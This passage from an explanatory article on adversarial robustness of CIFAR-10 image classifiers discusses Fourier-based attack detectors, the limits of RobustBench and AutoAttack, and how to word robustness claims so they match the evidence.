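The detector applies a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into coarse and fine patterns, and measures the strength of each pattern. A logistic regression or a random forest then uses these measurements to classify the image as attacked or clean. The table shows how often attacks fooled a CIFAR-10 network, and how often they did so without being detected.

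| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Also escaped logistic regression | Also escaped random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 100% | 7.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 99.3% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 54.3% | 42.7% |

DeepFool and this version of Carlini-Wagner look for small perturbations, while AutoAttack only has to stay within the budget. Lorenz and colleagues also tried AutoAttack with smaller budgets on ImageNet and on photographs of celebrities, and concluded that it was still prone to detection. AutoAttack became easier to detect as image resolution increased, whereas DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner remained hard to detect.

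However, the detector was no better against DeepFool than a coin toss, which would miss half of all attacks. It also raised false alarms. If the AutoAttack test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the reported scores imply that the random forest rejected about 8% of the clean ones. Any evaluation of a system with this detector would have to count those rejections as a loss of clean accuracy.

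The experiments also don't show that robust models are safer than RobustBench suggests. Lorenz and colleagues attacked networks without adversarial training, which are usually fooled by perturbations much smaller than 8/255, and they didn't adapt the attacks to the detector. An attacker who knew about the detector could search for images that fool both it and the classifier, as Tramèr and colleagues did with earlier defences.

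RobustBench defends ℓp robustness partly by citing work that uses robust models for transfer learning, interpretability and better generalisation. However, Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓp perturbations necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use.

The benchmark also assumes that a perturbation within the budget leaves the image's true label unchanged. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with a small human evaluation of images that had fooled their best model. People also gave some of these images a different label, because the attack had changed them so much that the original no longer fit.

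For those images, the model's "error" may be a reasonable reading of the altered picture. If so, the best achievable robust accuracy at 8/255 is below 100%, and some of the additional images broken by a stronger attack would be of this kind. AutoAttack breaks about 2,000 test images that the first-ranked model classifies correctly without an attack. If a Frank-Wolfe attack broke a few more, it would be worth showing them to people before treating them as new evidence of a weakness.

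### Wording a robustness claim

A claim should be no broader than the evidence for it. The table gives wordings for robustness claims on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, ranging from a result against one attack to a proof. The first four use results for Carmon's model, and the last uses a small network listed on RobustBench that was trained for verification.

| Wording | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
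| "The model resists this attack on 61.86% of test images: PGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps and five restarts." | The attack's full settings, including step size, and the number of images |
| "The model has 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack." | The complete standard version on all test images, with any warnings reported |
| "The lowest accuracy found so far is 59.42%." | AutoAttack, attacks designed for the defence if it has unusual components, and a search for published results |
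| "The model's robust accuracy is at most 59.42%." | A misclassified image within the budget for every test image counted as broken |
| "The model has 32.24% certified accuracy." | A correct proof for every image counted as robust |

The third and fourth wordings use the same number, but only the fourth is sure to remain true whatever attacks come later. The third depends on how hard people have tried to attack the model, so it can become outdated. Neither supports the statement that the model "has 59.42% robust accuracy", because that would require a proof of robustness for every remaining image.

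The verified network has only 44.73% clean accuracy and ranks 92nd on RobustBench, far below Carmon's model. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and verification shows that its true robust accuracy is at most 0.4 points lower. RobustBench ranks models by upper bounds on robust accuracy, so this certainty does not affect the network's rank.

Comparing the robustness of two models requires the same attack, budget and images for both. If either model has an unusual component, both also need attacks suited to their design, as the MeanSparse results show. Even then, the safest claim is that one model kept higher accuracy under those attacks. The claim should also include clean accuracy, which adversarial training usually lowers. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, *VanillaBench* found clean accuracy gaps of 4.8 to 7.8 points between robust models and standard models with the same architecture.

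A robustness claim always needs to specify a threat model. The package page from Croce and colleagues includes a test on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three models trained against ℓ∞ attacks classified only 22.0% to 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the kinds of image corruption in the collection these images come from, but fog is a clear exception.

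Chen and colleagues reported that, in targeted attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255 on one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, Frank-Wolfe succeeded on 24.3% of images and PGD on 24.0%. This result is too narrow to support the general claim that Frank-Wolfe is as strong as PGD. The broader claim that Frank-Wolfe is stronger than APGD on robust models would need the paired tests on several models outlined earlier.
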